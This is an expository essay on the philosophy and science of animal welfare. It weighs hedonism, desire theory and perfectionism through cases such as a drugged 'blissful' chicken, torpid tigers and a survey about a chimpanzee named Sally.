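# Pleasure, natural behaviour and meaning in judging whether an animal's existence is good

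## What is being asked when an animal's existence is judged?

Philosophers and animal welfare scientists both study what makes an animal's life good. Their answers conflict, and they bear on how people farm, breed, confine and protect animals. Suppose a chicken spends its whole life in a crowded shed, with little room to walk and no daylight, but feels blissful from hatching to slaughter. Some people think this life is good for the chicken because it never feels anything unpleasant. Others think the chicken has missed most of what belongs in a chicken's life, however it feels. Still others accept that the chicken fares well but object to the farmer who arranged its life this way. Lewis Bollard, who funds work on farm animal welfare, discussed a version of this case in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lewis Bollard on ending factory farming as soon as possible* (2017). He thought that a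 pure utilitarian (someone who judges acts only by the total welfare they produce) would consider the problem solved, but that many people would find the arrangement perverse.

*‘More than a feeling’* (Robbins, Franks and von Keyserlingk, 2018) suggests that people judge an animal's welfare by its circumstances as well as its feelings. The analysis covered 473 of the 502 Americans recruited online. Each read one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee named Sally. She lived either in the jungle, healthy and with companions and offspring, or alone and unhealthy in a research facility, where she was given psychoactive drugs every day. In each setting she felt either excellent or terrible almost all the time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the welfare of the free Sally who felt terrible at 4.02 on average, and that of the drugged Sally who felt excellent at 2.94. When the question used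 the word "well-being" instead, the averages were closer, at 3.70 and 3.24. Feelings also mattered, as Sally scored higher in both settings when she was happy than when she was miserable.

In the experiment, health and natural living varied together, so the results can't show which of them affected the ratings. Weary and Robbins (2019), in *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare*, add that some readers may not have believed that a drug could keep an animal happy. They also describe a similar experiment with about 600 people and a herd of dairy cows, in which protection from heat stress affected the ratings more than access to pasture did. So people do not always put nature before comfort. A survey can also only show what people think welfare is, and the majority could be wrong.

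### Three questions

People disagree about the chicken partly because they are answering different questions. One is whether the life is good for the animal. This is a question about welfare, or how well a life goes for the one who lives it (many philosophers say "well-being"). Another is whether it was right to bring the animal into existence, a choice somebody made before there was any animal to benefit or harm. A third is whether people treat the animal rightly once it exists.

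A breeder mates two flat-faced dogs, knowing that the puppies will struggle for breath on hot days. One puppy goes to an attentive owner and over twelve years has many more good days than bad ones. Someone could consistently hold that this life is good for the dog, that the breeder should have chosen different parents, and that the owner treats the dog well. It is hard to say whom the breeder harmed, though, because different parents would have produced a different puppy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the owner shut the dog in a hot car for an afternoon, that would be wrong, but the dog's life as a whole may still be good for it.

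Animal welfare scientists sometimes make the same distinction between welfare and treatment. Robbins and colleagues quote Marc Bracke's 2001 dissertation, in which a permanently euphoric, drugged animal has high welfare by definition, though Bracke allows that one may question whether drugging it is morally acceptable. Sandøe, Christiansen and Appleby (2003), in *Farm animal welfare*, likewise separate the question of what a good animal life is from that of which farming purposes are legitimate.

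A life worth living, as the term is used here, contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. Some lives can fail to meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the example of someone in the most terrible, unending agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. The philosopher David Benatar argues that existence always has negative value overall for any individual that has welfare. Most writers on animals assume that some lives are worth living, but disagree about which goods and bads to count.

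### Intrinsic and instrumental value

Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about or prevents. One thing can have both kinds of value, or be good in one way and bad in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* illustrates this with the proverb "once bitten, twice shy". The pain of a bite is bad in itself, but it may be useful because it teaches the victim to avoid worse pain later.

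Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, draws a finer distinction between the constituents, conditions and indicators of welfare. Constituents are whatever is intrinsically good or bad for the animal. Conditions, such as shelter, matter because they affect the constituents. Indicators are observable signs of how the animal is faring, for instance a raised heart rate under stress. Much apparent agreement about animals conceals disagreement about which things are constituents and which are conditions. Nearly everyone wants hens to have room to stretch their wings. Some people value the room as a condition of welfare because cramped hens feel frustrated, so this reason for providing it would not apply to a hen that didn't mind being cramped. Others consider moving as a bird moves a constituent of welfare, which gives them a reason to provide the room even if the hen wouldn't mind going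 without it.

Intrinsic value here means value *for the animal*. A painting by Vermeer may be good in itself, but nothing is good for the painting. Similarly, a rare butterfly may be precious to conservationists even if its own life goes badly.

### Theories of what is good for an animal

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which they developed mainly with humans in mind. Most philosophers assume that one theory covers every creature whose life can go well or badly. Some, including Christine Korsgaard, allow one account for humans and another for other animals, so a person could accept hedonism about chickens but reject it about people.

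Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. The valence of an experience is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. In the simplest version of the theory, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, an experience counts for more if it is more intense or lasts longer. If a hen has ten hours of mild contentment at intensity 1 and two hours of pain at intensity 4, her day has a balance of 10 − 8 = +2. These units are invented, and no instrument measures them. On this theory, a poor diet or a small cage makes an animal worse off only if it makes the animal feel worse. *Animal Morality* (2018), a paper on whether animals can act from moral motives, notes that under hedonism, taking away an animal's freedom harms it only if the animal feels worse, at once or later.

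According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that its subject gets what it wants, with stronger desires counting for more. The subject doesn't need to feel satisfied, as long as the desired thing happens. If a goose can want its mate to be safe, and the mate is safe on the far side of the lake, then the goose is better off in that respect even if it feels nothing new. A desire theorist would still need to know whether the "blissful" chicken in the shed wants to perch, forage or get out.

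Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. A list might include friendship, play and knowledge. Pleasure can be on it too, so these theorists can accept that the chicken's bliss is worth something while denying that it is the only thing that matters. The best-known attempt to explain what belongs on the list, and why, is perfectionism, the theory that a being's good lies in developing and using the capacities typical of its kind. Writers on animals often put this in terms of an animal's telos, or nature, meaning the needs, drives and activities characteristic of its kind. A hedonist can value a pig's rooting in the soil for the pleasure the pig takes in it, while a perfectionist can value it as part of living well as a pig. Critics of objective lists find it odd that something could be good for a creature that neither likes nor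 wants it. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit an individual only when it also enjoys or desires them.

### Three conceptions in animal welfare science

Scientists who study farm, laboratory and zoo animals have separately distinguished three concerns: that animals should feel well, that their bodies and behaviour should function well, and that they should lead natural lives. In *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns*, Fraser, Weary and colleagues (1997) use the example of two dog-owners who meet on a walk to show how these concerns lead people to different judgements. One dog gets regular veterinary care, low-fat food and a leash. The other has burrs in its coat, eats generously but at odd hours, and has never worn a collar; cars killed its owner's two previous dogs. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog.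 Appleby and Sandøe (2002), in *Philosophical Debate on the Nature of Well-Being*, matched the three concerns roughly to the philosophical theories.

| Conception | What good welfare consists in | Nearest philosophical theory |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Pleasant experience, and freedom from prolonged or intense suffering | Hedonism; sometimes desire theory |
| Biological functioning | Health, growth, and normal working of body and behaviour | Perfectionism or another objective list |
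| Natural living | A life that develops and uses the animal's natural adaptations | Perfectionism, through the idea of telos |

Philosophical theories of well-being match the approaches in animal welfare science only loosely. Desire theory has no separate scientific counterpart, because researchers who test what animals choose may interpret the choices in two ways. They may take a hen's preference for a nest box as evidence of what she enjoys, or they may think that getting the nest box in itself makes her better off. Appleby and Sandøe complain that scientists often don't make clear which they mean.

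In many cases the three conceptions agree. A pig that cannot huddle with others in the cold, for example, feels bad, may fall ill and cannot use an adaptation it has. Fraser and colleagues give two cases in which the conceptions differ. A calf that drinks its milk from a bucket gets adequate food but still has a strong, frustrated desire to suck, which someone who looked only at health would miss. A pig that breathes polluted air may develop lung damage without seeming to notice, so someone who looked only at feelings may miss the harm.

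Policy can depend on which conception of welfare is used. Weary and Robbins recount two scientific reviews of gestation stalls, the narrow crates in which farmers keep pregnant sows. One emphasised growth, reproduction, injury and health, and found that stalls can meet pigs' welfare requirements. The other emphasised fear and frustration, and found serious problems even in the best stalls. More data on litter sizes would not have settled that dispute. According to *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* (2025), nearly sixty years of research have produced no commonly accepted understanding of animal welfare. Some recent work combines the conceptions. In *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare*, Rault, Bateson and colleagues (2025) define positive welfare as flourishing through mostly positive mental states together with "the development of competence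 and resilience", and they include a role for choice and the pursuit of goals. The definition leaves open whether competence is good in itself or good because capable animals tend to feel better.

### Meaning, moral status and rights

Welfare is easy to confuse with meaning in life, a value that some lives are said to have through purpose or contribution. A guide dog that leads its owner through traffic for eight years may contribute a great deal but find the work tiring. Duncan Purves and Nicolas Delon tie meaning to valuable results that an individual brings about through its own intentional actions. Thomas (2018) summarises and disputes their account in *Can Only Human Lives Be Meaningful?*. Whether a dog's life can have such meaning is a separate question from whether the dog is better off for it.

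Moral status is a separate idea. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people must take it into account whether or not it is useful to them. A miserable hen has as much moral status as a happy one. Weary and Robbins point out that confusing these ideas leads some scientists to argue that, because we worry only about the welfare of creatures that can feel, welfare must consist of feelings. Which creatures have welfare is a separate question from what their welfare consists in. Even if only conscious animals can fare well or badly, their health or freedom may still count towards their welfare.

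Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fish welfare in a changing world* that even a complete account of an animal's welfare does not tell anyone how to act. Deciding how to act also requires an ethical principle. Welfarism is the view that every moral reason ultimately rests on somebody's welfare. Other views add the animal's rights, dignity or integrity, which people could violate without making its life worse. In the debate over genetically modified farmed fish, for example, utilitarians ask mainly whether the fish will suffer, while defenders of animal rights also object to altering a fish so that it serves better as an instrument.

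Welfarism and hedonism are separate views, and someone can hold either without the other. A welfarist who accepts an objective-list theory of welfare can say that the blissful chicken is badly off because it never forages, and that nothing else is wrong with how it is kept. A hedonist who believes in rights can say that the chicken is very well off but that the farmer still wrongs it. Both would object to the shed, but they might disagree about a reform that gave the birds straw to scratch in and changed nothing else.

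### Four cases

The disagreement is easiest to follow through particular animals, such as a chicken that lives in a crowded shed but feels bliss because the farmer drugs its feed. *Palliative Farming* (2022) examines this practice and considers objections about the animal's welfare separately from objections about its rights.

One case concerns hens bred blind so that they fare better on commercial egg farms. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014) note in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* that many people find the idea repellent, although anyone who thinks that only welfare matters seems bound to endorse it if the hens do fare better. The case also involves the choice to create an animal, since a hen bred blind never had sight to lose.

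The comfortable captive has regular meals, a vet and agreeable company, and shows no sign of minding its confinement. Nobody has drugged it or altered its genes. If it lacks anything, it lacks the use of abilities that its surroundings never require.

A free-living animal's life contains both good and bad. A hare feeds where it likes, outruns most predators and breeds several times. It also carries parasites, goes hungry in late winter and is eventually killed by a fox. A hedonist has to ask how this life felt to the hare, hour by hour. A perfectionist will also want to count the running itself, apart from how it felt.

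## Why hold that only an animal's feelings matter to its welfare?

A hedonist would judge the hare's life as a whole by adding up the valence of its moments. Valence is positive when the hare enjoys a moment, negative when it suffers, and zero when it does neither. Lifetime welfare is therefore W = ∫ v(t) dt, where v(t) is the valence at time t and the integral runs from the start of the hare's conscious life to its death.

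Suppose two chickens each live for 42 days. One lives in a crowded shed, where a drug in its feed keeps it content, and its experience averages, say, +6 a day. The other forages in an orchard. It often enjoys itself, but it also gets cold, loses fights and runs from dogs, and its experience averages, say, +4 a day. According to hedonism, the drugged bird has the better life, because its lifetime welfare is 42 × 6 = 252 and the forager's is 42 × 4 = 168.

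The forager's total already includes whatever pleasure it takes in scratching and pecking, so a hedonist can't add anything for the foraging itself. Someone who values foraging for its own sake can, but they would have to value 42 days of it at more than 84 units to reverse the ranking. A longer life could also reverse it. If the forager lived for 64 days at the same average, its total would be 256.

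The simple sum ignores the order of events. A bird that averages +6 a day for 41 days and scores −78 on its last day totals 168, the same as the forager. Some hedonists think that the distribution of good and bad times matters too. Browning (2019), in *If I Could Talk to the Animals*, a philosophy thesis on measuring animal welfare, leaves that question open and holds only that welfare depends in some way on experience over a lifetime.

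Hedonists use "pleasure" for every kind of pleasant experience, from comfort to relief, but they disagree about what makes them all pleasures. Some think these experiences share a distinctive feeling. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a feeling is a pleasure only if its subject at least implicitly recognises it as desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition demanding, since a creature unable to recognise a feeling as desirable could have no such pleasure. Hedonists who want their theory to cover chickens therefore have a reason to prefer a simpler account.

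A related view is broader than hedonism. Dung assumes that the welfare of most animals consists entirely of conscious experience, but allows that experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant might contribute to it. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines conscious beings that have no emotions. Killing one of them for no reason seems monstrous, perhaps because its perceptions and thoughts are worth something to it. On this view, seeing daylight might be good for a chicken even if the chicken took no pleasure in it.

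### The case for hedonism

Many arguments for hedonism about animals start from Bentham's view that the question to ask about them is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. Browning observes that most people would object to someone pulling the ear off a cat but not to someone pulling a branch off a tree. The difference seems to be that the cat feels it. Browning argues that if we care about the cat's welfare because things feel good or bad to the cat, it is natural to conclude that its welfare consists of those feelings.

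But this conclusion doesn't follow from Bentham's question alone. Which creatures have welfare is a separate matter from what makes them better or worse off, as *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* also points out.

A more direct argument is that nothing can benefit an animal without affecting its experience. A horse is no better off when a stranger in another country admires a photograph of it. Browning asks whether health, natural behaviour and the satisfaction of preferences each seem to affect welfare when they make no difference to the animal's experience, and whether we would accept worse feelings in exchange for more of any of them.

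Most of the examples concern health. As a zoo worker, Browning looked after a lemur that had lost an arm and got around its enclosure happily on three limbs. Browning thinks it would be odd to say that its welfare was poor. An animal with a tumour it can't feel has a health problem but not yet a welfare problem. Zoos used to keep animals in bare concrete cages to protect them from disease, but largely stopped because the animals' boredom and frustration outweighed the benefit. A painless illness that shortens an animal's life does harm it, but a hedonist can explain this by the pleasures the animal will miss.

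These examples will mainly persuade people who already share Browning's reactions. A perfectionist may think the lemur was worse off without its arm, even if only slightly. And someone who agrees that benefits must affect experience can still reject hedonism. On a hybrid theory, a pig benefits from company only if it enjoys the company, but real company is better for it than an equally enjoyable illusion. To exclude this theory, hedonists need the stronger claim that two lives which feel exactly alike must be equally good, which few of their opponents would grant.

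Hedonists can also argue that animals, unlike people, have no views about their lives as a whole. A woman may care more about having raised her children well than about how content she was while doing it, and some theories of welfare are based on such judgements. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the theory that welfare consists of satisfaction with one's life is really a kind of desire theory, based on what people want for their lives overall. If someone secretly drugged this woman into contentment, she might lose the life she wanted. A chicken presumably has no such plans, so drugging it would not deprive it of a life it wanted.

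This argument counts against theories that make welfare depend on the individual's own judgement of its life, but not against objective lists, which don't require such a judgement. Browning accepts that someone could defend an objective list for animals, but says this would need separate arguments, since philosophers' usual examples, such as autonomy and authenticity, mean little in most animals' lives. Great apes may be an exception.

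Hedonism is also simple. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins describes hens that could enter an enriched area with litter for dustbathing. The hens chose it, but they also had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol and laid eggs with thinner shells. Anyone who counts feelings, health and natural behaviour as separate goods has to decide how much each is worth. A hedonist only has to judge how the hens felt, and can use their choices, hormones and eggshells as evidence. But a hedonist still has to weigh different feelings, such as fear against comfort or hunger against boredom.

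The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simplicity is an advantage in a theory but doesn't necessarily make it better overall. It also considers an argument about why the things people think are good, such as friendship and achievement, are good. Hedonists think the best explanation is always that they bring pleasure, and that the goodness of pleasure needs no similar explanation. Their opponents can reply that friendship is good because of what it is. So the argument appeals most to people who already lean towards hedonism.

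### Should the definition of welfare mention consciousness?

Browning argues that scientists and moral philosophers need the same concept of welfare, because otherwise people could not use the scientists' findings to decide how to treat animals. Welfare has to be something that matters morally and that scientists can measure. Feelings clearly matter morally. They are private, but if they affect animals' behaviour and physiology, scientists can infer them from those effects.

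Dawkins doubts that scientists can reliably tell what an animal feels. In the 1980s she was among the first to define animal welfare in terms of feelings, but she now says that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and "has what it wants", whether or not it is conscious. Birch (2022), in *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?*, sets out what he takes to be her strongest argument. In some experiments, people shown an angry face too briefly to see it consciously still sweat as if afraid. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can guess better than chance the emotion on a face that they can't consciously see. Perhaps, then, the brain can produce a fear response without conscious fear. If so, we may not be able to tell what an animal feels from a similar response.

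In a judgement bias test, a standard test of welfare, researchers show an animal an ambiguous signal and see whether it behaves as if it expects a reward. They treat such "optimistic" behaviour as a sign of good welfare. But if an unconscious state could cause the same behaviour, it is hard to confirm that the test measures a feeling.

Birch finds the evidence for unconscious emotion suggestive but not overwhelming. Even if people don't consciously see a face, they may consciously feel the fear it causes, and some patients with damage to the visual cortex could describe the feeling that an unseen face gave them. Another experiment supported unconscious emotion, because participants told to use their feelings did no better at judging the faces. But only 4 of the 19 said they had tried to. Birch thinks unconscious emotion is credible enough to be a real problem for animal welfare science.

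Dawkins's definition avoids the problem. Under it, a bird that keeps flying into the bars of its cage has poor welfare whatever it feels, because it clearly wants to get out. Birch objects that the definition leaves out what makes welfare morally important. A paramecium, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, can be more or less healthy, and it backs away from strong salt solution. Yet ignoring what it "wants" is at worst a much smaller failing than ignoring the suffering of a conscious animal.

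One way out would be to use two concepts: functional welfare, which scientists could measure without settling what animals feel, and experienced welfare. Birch advises against this because researchers divided the concept of human consciousness in a similar way, and many of them then studied how the brain makes information available for reasoning and action, leaving aside what experience feels like. Birch recommends keeping one concept of animal welfare and defining it partly in terms of consciousness. This position is weaker than hedonism, since the definition Birch favours includes health as well as feelings.

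### What animals want

Desire theory, as Heathwood states it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, covers every creature that has welfare, not only people. In practice it often agrees with hedonism, because animals usually enjoy getting what they want and dislike being prevented from getting it. If the drugged chicken wants nothing it doesn't have, both theories imply that it is doing well. If it still wants to perch but the drug keeps it from minding that it can't, a desire theorist, unlike a hedonist, will say that the shed makes it worse off in that respect.

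Wanting and enjoying are separate processes in the brain. Browning cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting depends on dopamine and enjoying on opioids. Changes in dopamine can make animals seek and eat more food without changing the facial expressions that indicate enjoyment. So an animal can want something without enjoying it when it gets it, as some people do with gambling, and it can enjoy something it never wanted. Browning thinks that in both cases the enjoyment is what matters to welfare.

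Desire theorists' standard reply about people is that what counts is what someone would want if well informed, or wants on reflection, so a compulsive gambler's wish to stop can outweigh the urge to bet. This is harder to apply to animals. Browning argues that an ideally rational parrot would be so unlike a real one that its wants would be a poor guide to what is good for real parrots. And if we worked out its wants by asking what would make a parrot happiest, we would be using hedonism. *Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals* warns that if only reflective preferences count, the interests of many animals that can suffer will not count.

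Breeding raises another problem, because breeders can change what an animal wants. Browning imagines a zoo whose tigers pace along the fence. The zoo breeds from its quietest tigers until, after a few generations, it has "torpid tigers" that don't want to roam or hunt. They sleep all day and get up only to eat. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about people whose hardships have taught them not to hope for more. But a person like that may once have wanted more, or may come to want it, whereas the torpid tiger never wanted to hunt.

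A desire theorist could say that a tiger with many satisfied wants is better off than a tiger with few. But then breeders could improve a tiger's life by giving it many trivial wants that are easy to satisfy. If welfare instead depends on the proportion of its wants that an animal satisfies, the torpid tiger's life is as good as any tiger's could be.

Hedonists may be able to explain why the torpid tiger's life seems disappointing. It may be content but go without the pleasure of hunting, so that it averages +2 a day while an ordinary tiger with enough to do averages +5. It would still be better off than a frustrated tiger at −1. Browning gives this explanation, but also suggests that the unease may have nothing to do with welfare. Zoo visitors often complain when they see big cats asleep, although big cats in the wild also sleep for most of the day. If the torpid tiger did average +5, a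 hedonist would have to accept that its welfare was as good as the ordinary tiger's.

### The experience machine and the oyster

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He asks us to imagine a machine that could give us any experiences we wanted. While connected, we would believe that everything was real. Most people say they wouldn't connect. Nozick thought this was because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and because we want to be a certain kind of person rather than an "indeterminate blob" in a tank. If a real life is better for someone than a simulated life that feels the same, hedonism is false.

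Hedonists doubt that these reactions are reliable. When we imagine life in the machine, we know that it is an illusion, but the person inside does not. Browning describes a 2014 study in which the philosopher Dan Weijers changed the story so that people were already in a machine and could leave it for a slightly worse but real life. Far fewer people then chose reality. They may simply prefer the life they think they already have. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't prove hedonism, because the same bias could explain why people stay in the machine.

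People may also refuse to connect to the machine for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. A father might refuse because his children need him, even if he thinks he would be better off in the machine. Browning adds that people enjoy feeling that they run their own lives, so a hedonist can count autonomy as a source of pleasure. That doesn't fully answer Nozick, since the machine could produce that feeling too.

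Suppose somebody connects a dog to such a machine, and it seems to the dog that it is running on a beach with its owner. The dog can't consider the offer beforehand, so someone else has to decide for it. Nozick's point about wanting to be a certain kind of person doesn't seem to apply, because dogs presumably have no such ambitions. But the dog may want its owner to be there, not just to experience her being there. If so, a desire theorist can say the machine doesn't give the dog what it wants. Browning, however, doubts that most animals have desires about anything beyond their immediate experience.

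The drugged chicken differs from this dog because it doesn't even have the illusion of foraging. It just feels good in the shed. People who find its life poor may be reacting to how little it experiences, rather than to its happiness being artificial. On Dung's broader view, they could be right that this makes its life poor, even though only the chicken's experience affects its welfare.

Another objection concerns how hedonists add up pleasure over time. Plato wrote that a life of pleasure without memory or thought would be the life of an oyster. The philosopher Roger Crisp asks us to imagine a soul choosing between two lives before birth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild, steady pleasure, like that of someone floating drunk in a warm bath, but can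 live for as long as the soul likes.

Suppose Haydn's life averages +10 a year and the oyster's averages +0.1. Over 77 years Haydn's total is 770, which the oyster passes after 7,700 years. However faint the oyster's pleasure, its total will exceed Haydn's if it lives long enough, yet many people would still choose to be Haydn.

Some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life would be better, and say that we can't really imagine such lengths of time. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued instead that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others, so Haydn's pleasure in composing could be worth more than any amount of the oyster's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection is that "quality" must mean either more pleasure, in which case the oyster could still match Haydn by living long enough, or something other than pleasure, in which case the theory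 is no longer hedonism. Defenders of Mill need to show that the kind of pleasure can matter in itself.

This objection may also apply to hedonism about animals. We can replace Haydn with an elephant that lives for 60 years among its relatives, explores, plays and raises calves. If the elephant's life still seems better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, the objection doesn't depend on music or anything else that only people can do. But we may prefer the elephant's life because it is more like our own, so our preference is weak evidence about what is good for elephants and oysters.

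### One theory for every species?

Someone who accepts hedonism about animals but not about people could agree with Nozick about people and still think the drugged chicken has a better life than the forager. Dung finds hedonism more plausible for animals than for people, because it is less clear that knowledge, accomplishment and autonomy matter for their own sake in an animal's life than in a person's.

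Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) argues against this kind of division. Invariabilism is the view that the same theory of welfare is true of every creature that has welfare, and variabilism denies this. Frugé's *Structuring Wellbeing* summarises Lin's two main arguments. The first is that a single theory is simpler, so we should prefer it if other things are equal. The second is that nobody has a good explanation of why different things would be good in themselves for different kinds of creature. Lin considers and rejects several.

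The obvious explanation, that people can reflect on their lives and chickens can't, shows why people can be autonomous but not why autonomy is good for them. An objective-list theorist can explain the same facts with a single theory, on which pleasure, friendship, knowledge and autonomy are good for any creature that has them. If pleasure is the only one of these that chickens can have, hedonism will give the right answers about chickens even though it is false, but it will give wrong answers about pigs if they can form friendships.

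Applying one theory of welfare to creatures that can reflect and another to those that can't also raises the problem of where to draw the line. Human ancestors developed their mental abilities gradually, as children do, so at some point a very small difference in ability would change what welfare consists of. A variabilist could reply that the new goods matter only slightly at first and become more important as the ability develops.

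Frugé proposes a compromise that separates the things that are good for an individual from what makes them good for it. In his view, what makes something good for any creature is that the creature values it, but creatures value different things, so different things are good for them. A dog can value having enough to eat, but it can't value free jazz as the saxophonist Ornette Coleman did. Frugé thinks that valuing can be very simple, and that even infants and dogs can do it, because they respond to comfort as something good for them.

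This answers Lin's demand for an explanation, but it doesn't support hedonism about animals. In Frugé's view, if a dog values its owner's company, the company itself can be good for the dog, as well as the pleasure it brings. Hedonism would be true only of animals that value nothing except pleasant experience.

Others defend separate theories of welfare for people and animals. *Human and Animal Well‐Being* (2021) argues that people benefit from satisfying desires for which they can give reasons, while a different desire theory applies to animals. It also replies to Lin's claim that the correct theory can't vary between people and animals.

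If Lin is right, anyone who thinks the experience machine refutes hedonism about people must also reject hedonism about chickens. Browning suspects that one theory is true of both, but thinks the arguments against hedonism about people are weak. Someone who finds those arguments convincing but still wants to be a hedonist about chickens needs a better explanation of the difference than human intelligence alone.

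### What people think about a hypothetical chimpanzee

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would say about cases like these, and Robbins and colleagues tested this directly in their experiment with Sally the chimpanzee. They told participants that the story might not be realistic, asked them to suspend disbelief, and excluded anyone who reported being unable to believe the description of Sally's feelings. Participants rated Sally's welfare, well-being and quality of life, and said how far they agreed that she was happy and had a life worth living.

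The table shows how many points each change added to Sally's average rating on the seven-point scale, starting from the version in which she is captive, unhealthy and miserable.

| Judgement | Captive, unhealthy, miserable | Added by feeling excellent | Added by a free, healthy life | Extra when both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1.46 | +2.54 | +0.72 | +1.64 |
| Welfare | 2.11 | +0.92 | +1.83 | +1.57 |
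| Well-being | 1.83 | +1.56 | +1.75 | +1.43 |
| Quality of life | 1.88 | +0.99 | +2.13 | +1.44 |
| Life worth living | 2.95 | +0.60 | +2.33 | +0.46 |

The welfare figures add up to 6.43 for the Sally who is free, healthy and happy. Feeling excellent instead of terrible raised her welfare rating by 0.92 points in the research facility and by 2.49 in the jungle, so good feelings made more difference to the rating when the rest of her life was good. This pattern was clear for every judgement except "life worth living", where the extra 0.46 could easily be due to chance.

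The gap between the free, miserable Sally and the captive, happy one was about two-thirds of a standard deviation for "welfare", a moderately large difference, but only about a quarter for "well-being". It was largest for "life worth living", where the free, miserable Sally averaged 5.32 and the captive, happy one 3.46. So on average, people agreed that a chimpanzee who felt terrible almost all the time had a life worth living. A hedonist would say her life contains far more bad than good. Some participants may have understood the phrase differently, perhaps to mean that her life had value or deserved protection.

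The answers about happiness are harder to interpret. Participants read that Sally felt excellent almost all the time in both settings, but they rated her happiness at 4.00 in the research facility and 6.36 in the jungle. Robbins and colleagues think that words like "happy" and "welfare" both describe how an individual feels and evaluate the life it leads. Earlier experiments found something similar when people judged other people's happiness. But if participants doubted that Sally could feel so good in captivity, they weren't comparing equal feelings, and a hedonist could have given the same ratings. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain that participants imagined equal pleasure in both settings.

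Robbins and colleagues point out that the results are also compatible with desire theory. Participants may have assumed that the captive Sally wanted companions and somewhere to roam, and may have rated her welfare as low because she wasn't getting what she wanted.

Robbins and colleagues argue that the everyday meaning of "welfare" matters because animal welfare science is supposed to serve the public. If a scientist reported that a drugged, solitary chimpanzee had excellent welfare, many people would misunderstand the claim. But hedonists don't have to use the word as most people do, because their claim is about what is good for animals, and they could make it without the word "welfare".

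Weary and Robbins review this and other research and conclude that people give different weight to feelings, health and natural living in different cases. People also consider things outside these three, such as an animal's relationship with the person who looks after it. Sally's health and surroundings varied together, so a better test of hedonism would keep her healthy and in company in both versions and change only whether her good mood came from her life or from a drug.

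## Is living according to its nature good for an animal in itself?

Some people who gave the drugged Sally a low welfare rating may have thought that a chimpanzee should climb, forage and live in a group, whether or not she misses doing so. Several philosophers similarly hold that an animal fares well by living as its nature equips it to live. If they are right, the blissful chicken in the shed could be badly off without feeling it.

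### Rollin's account of telos

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin brought the word "telos" into modern debates about animals in the 1970s. The idea comes from Aristotle, who described each living thing as a set of functions, such as moving, feeding, sensing and reproducing, which it performs in the way its kind does. Rollin calls a pig's telos "the pigness of the pig". In *Cultural variation, animal welfare and telos* (2007), he argues that an animal's telos is easier for careful observers to discover than human nature is, because culture shapes animals much less, if at all.

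Rollin's worst example of farming that ignores telos is the sow stall. Sows forage in soft soil and cover about a mile a day. They build nests on hillsides so that waste drains away, and they take turns looking after one another's piglets. A stall measures two by three by seven feet and has a slatted concrete floor. The sow can't turn around in it and develops pressure sores and bad feet and legs.

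According to Rollin, traditional farmers did well only if their animals did, so they had a selfish reason to respect the animals' telos, or nature. Industrial farming removed that reason, because new technology kept animals productive in conditions that didn't suit them. Rollin wants the law to protect the essentials of an animal's nature, much as rights protect speech and property because people consider these essential to human life.

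Rollin ties telos closely to feelings, so his view is not that an animal can lose something it never misses. He defines good welfare as meeting the needs that "matter to the animal and affect its feelings" because of its nature. An animal whose telos was completely satisfied would be completely happy. The stall is bad for the sow because she minds it. If nothing in her nature made her mind it, Rollin would have little reason to say that it harmed her, and he accepts that chickens engineered to prefer confinement would be better off than ordinary chickens with frustrated needs. His account explains why a sow suffers in conditions that a snail might tolerate, but not how a contented animal could be missing something.

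### Perfectionism and capabilities

Perfectionism does offer an explanation. A chicken that never scratches, runs or raises chicks has lost the use of capacities typical of its kind. The loss is the difference between the life it leads and the life a chicken could lead, which exists even if the chicken doesn't notice it. Similarly, perfectionists think that a child who grew up without language because nobody ever spoke to them would miss a great deal, even if they didn't know language existed.

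The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reaches a similar conclusion through the capabilities approach, which focuses on what an individual is really able to do and be. Her list of human capabilities includes health, play and relationships with others. She extends the approach to animals on the principle that it is good for a being "to flourish as the kind of thing it is", so each species needs its own list.

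A capability is an opportunity that an individual may have without using. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. Similarly, according to the capabilities approach, a hen that has straw but doesn't scratch in it today has lost nothing, while a hen on a bare floor has lost something even if she is just as content. A strict perfectionist would also count it as a loss if a hen had straw all her life and never scratched in it.

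Both views need a way to decide which capacities belong to an animal's nature. Musschenga, in *Naturalness*, takes up the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument about humans. Genes alone aren't enough to decide this, because members of a species differ genetically and the same genes produce different traits in different environments. So a perfectionist has to specify the traits an animal develops in a normal environment. But people tend to call an environment normal because it produces traits they already value. For instance, children with the inherited disorder PKU need a special diet to prevent a build-up of amino acids that would damage their mental development. We consider the diet part of a suitable environment for them because we already think mental development is good.

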